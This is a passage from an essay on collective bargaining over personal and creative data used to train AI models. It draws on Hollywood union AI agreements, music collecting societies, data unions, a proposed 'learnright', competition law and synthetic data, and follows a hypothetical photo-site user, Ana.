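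A strike over old data would be much more effective if people could keep that data out of the next model. Developers replace their models often, and leaving withdrawn pictures out of the next training run would cost far less than retraining the current model. Meta told the Cologne court that it would do something similar with data it could not fully delete from a trained model. A law could go further and require early retraining once a large share of contributors had withdrawn, which would give a union a threshold to aim for. Without that rule, each withdrawal is separate and puts almost no pressure on the developer.

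Unions also need a way to make requests in bulk. Kyi and colleagues note that California lets people appoint an agent to make data requests for them. The state has built a website where a resident can send one deletion request to every registered data broker, and brokers had to start acting on these requests in August 2026. Brokers sell data about people they do not deal with directly, so the system does not generally cover a photo site's data about its own users. Extending it to such sites, and to developers that hold copies, would let a union withdraw millions of people's pictures in a day.

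### What Hollywood's unions won

Film and television actors have a union, SAG-AFTRA, that can stop production. Their 2023 strike led to rules on *digital replicas*, computer-generated copies of a performer's voice or likeness. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024) explains that the employer owns a replica it makes of an actor, but needs her consent to use it and must usually pay her again. But a producer may decline to hire an actor who will not agree to a scan, according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024).

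The actors got much less for existing performances. DLA Piper (2023), a law firm, pointed out that nothing in the agreement stopped studios from training AI on those performances. The union won only a promise of regular meetings about possible payment.

A July 2025 agreement with studios including Activision and Electronic Arts also lets video game performers suspend their consent to the generation of new material during a strike (Malay Mail, 2025). Without this right, a company could keep working through a strike by using replicas made with the performers' earlier consent. Ana's licence has no such clause. A similar clause would help any group whose members gave permission before they had a reason to withdraw it.

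The film and television agreement that began in July 2026 extends these protections. It treats replicas differently from training, as the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) shows.

| Use | What the studio must do |
|---|---|
| A replica that the studio did not make | Get consent and pay at least the day rate for a performer |
| A replica that dubs a performance into another language | Get consent, for films and programmes that start shooting from July 2027 |
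| A replica during a strike | Not use it, if the use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work |
| A paid licence that lets an outside company train a public AI system on performances | Tell the union and, if asked, meet to discuss the licence and any payment |

The duty to discuss training applies only when the studio licenses performances to an unaffiliated company for money. Under this clause, a studio would not have to tell the union if it trained its own model or supplied one to its parent company, as Twitch allegedly did for Amazon.

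The other Hollywood unions got no better terms on AI training. Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026) describes similar rights to notice and discussion for writers, and new duties to be transparent with directors. RedShark News (2026) adds that studios need not pay writers when scripts are used to train AI, and suggests that the writers accepted $321 million for their health plan in place of stronger rules.

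SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, called collective bargaining the "fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Actors Union Pushes for Tax On AI Film Characters to Curb Use* (2026). He has a good case for replicas, since studios need actors to work for them again and no American statute gave actors such detailed protection so quickly. But the union has won only discussions about its members' old performances, even though it can shut down Hollywood, so users of a photo site should expect less.

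Even a strong union has trouble representing all its members. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reports that only 19.25% of ballots were returned, so roughly 18% of members voted for the agreement. A data union whose members had far less at stake would probably have even lower turnout.

### Collective licences, data unions and workers' records

Songwriters have long relied on collecting societies to license their work in bulk. Sweden's society, Stim, introduced a licence for AI training in September 2025. Its German counterpart, GEMA, brought a case that few songwriters could have afforded alone, suing OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. A Munich court ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised the lyrics.

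These societies have members, lists of works and decades of payment records, none of which photo site users have. They also face the problem of old consent. A songwriter who joined in 1990 authorised her society to license radio and records. A licence for AI training may go as far beyond what she had in mind as the photo site's deal went beyond what Ana had in mind. A society can ask its members to vote, but a majority vote cannot determine what a member who did not vote agreed to in 1990.

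Data unions for ordinary users are much less developed. Facebook users in the Netherlands launched a "Data Labour Union" in 2018, and Quartz later described several similar groups. One of the larger attempts began in 2024, when about 140,000 people contributed their Reddit data to a pool organised by the start-up Vana. They used Reddit's export tool to obtain many years of their posts, which shows that a group can assemble an old archive without the platform's help. Members received digital tokens and a say in how to use the pool. The group does not appear to have announced any sale close to the $60 million a year that Google pays Reddit, and Google did not need the pool because it could buy from Reddit.

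Workers have more bargaining power over records of their work, because their employer needs them to keep producing new ones. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied an assistant for customer-support staff that had learned from their colleagues' past chats. The assistant helped new staff a great deal and the best staff very little, although it had learned what good answers look like from the best staff's chats. The employer could say the chats belonged to the business because it had paid wages for the work. A union could reply that the wages covered answering customers, and ask for a bonus when the employer uses the answers to train a tool.

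Workers need to know what data their employer holds before they can bargain over it. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court ordered Uber and its rival Ola to give drivers more of the data they held about them. An EU directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, lets platform workers take their data elsewhere, including customers' ratings. In Germany, works councils can bargain over staff-monitoring technology before the employer installs it, which gives them a power over future records that users never had over their own.

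### A right to license learning

Collective bargaining is easier when people have a legal right to refuse. In *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025) propose a *learnright*, an exclusive right for copyright holders to license AI training on their work. A developer would need permission even if the training did not infringe current copyright law. They expect markets to produce a reasonable division of revenue, because AI can learn from many sources and no single owner could demand an excessive price.

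Because there are so many sources, prices would stay reasonable, but Ana could charge almost nothing unless she joined a group. A learnright would not protect her sister, who appears in the pictures but did not take them. The legislature would have to decide who owns the new right in old works. If a broad 2012 licence automatically included it, photo sites would collect the money. Nobody could have knowingly licensed a right that did not exist, so the better rule would leave it with the user until she agreed to part with it.

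A more cautious approach would impose a standard, non-exclusive licence only if the content is demonstrably valuable for AI training, its owners would rationally withdraw it if nobody paid them, and negotiating is too expensive or difficult for a voluntary deal. A small technical forum could meet all three conditions if it had lost its readers to AI summaries and was about to end public access.

Ana's old pictures would fail the test, because the site already has them and she cannot withdraw them. The test is meant to keep people supplying useful material, but her complaint is about a gain from material she supplied long ago. A rule can be a sensible way to secure future data and still give nothing to the people whose data trained the first models.

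### Competition law

American law exempts labour unions from much of competition law, which lets employees strike, but photo site users are not employees. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), independent lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, DC, jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The US Supreme Court treated this as illegal price-fixing. A data union that told its members to withhold their pictures until the price rose could face the same charge.

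Collective licences are legally safer. In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a licence covering millions of songs for one fee was not automatically illegal. This was partly because buyers could hardly negotiate for each song and composers remained free to sell their own rights separately. A data union could copy that arrangement, but letting members sell separately would weaken its bargaining position, because a developer could approach them one at a time and offer each a fraction of a cent.

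A legislature could let data unions bargain collectively by exempting them from competition law. The European Commission took a small step towards this in 2022 with guidelines that let some self-employed people bargain together if their position is similar to that of employees. The guidelines could help an illustrator who works mainly for one company, but not someone who uploads holiday pictures.

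### People outside the union and members who want to refuse

If 30 million of the site's users joined a union and withdrew their pictures, the developer could still license the pictures of the other 70 million. Users who didn't join might also benefit, since any limits the union won on face recognition would probably protect them too. Each user therefore has a reason to let others organise.

Under the *extended collective licences* used in the Nordic countries, a collecting society that represents enough authors of a certain kind can also license the work of similar authors who never joined, though they can usually opt out and can claim payment. A similar law for personal data would let a data union bargain over the whole archive, including data from people who had never agreed to it, unless they opted out. Spain proposed such a licence for AI training in November 2024 but withdrew the plan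 within months after artists objected. Many of them wanted to keep their work out of AI regardless of the price.

Members of a data union would be divided in the same way. If Ana wants her share and another member wants no AI trained on his face, a majority vote for the deal would satisfy only one of them. The union could ask each member separately and license only the pictures of those who agree. Every refusal would make the archive less valuable, but the union should accept that loss, because a majority can set the price for permissions members have given the union but has no authority to give away one that a member kept.

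### Synthetic data

Developers can also train on *synthetic data*, text or images that other models have generated. This limits what any union can charge, because a developer will not pay more for real data than an equally useful synthetic set would cost. But Meta persuaded the Cologne court that synthetic data would give it an inferior product, and a union could repeat that argument when asking Meta for payment.

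Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that models get worse when each generation trains on the output of the last. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that developers can largely avoid this by keeping the original human data and adding generated data to it. A company with a large archive of human data can therefore rely less on new human data, which weakens a strike by the people who supplied the archive.

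Users are in the best position to bargain before a developer first gets a copy of their data. Ana's site held the pictures for thirteen years before it licensed them, and until then the developer had to go to the site for them. A union with a right to advance notice could have set conditions on the transfer, or refused it for members whose licences did not allow it. Once the developer has the archive and has trained on it, the union must ask the developer to give something up.
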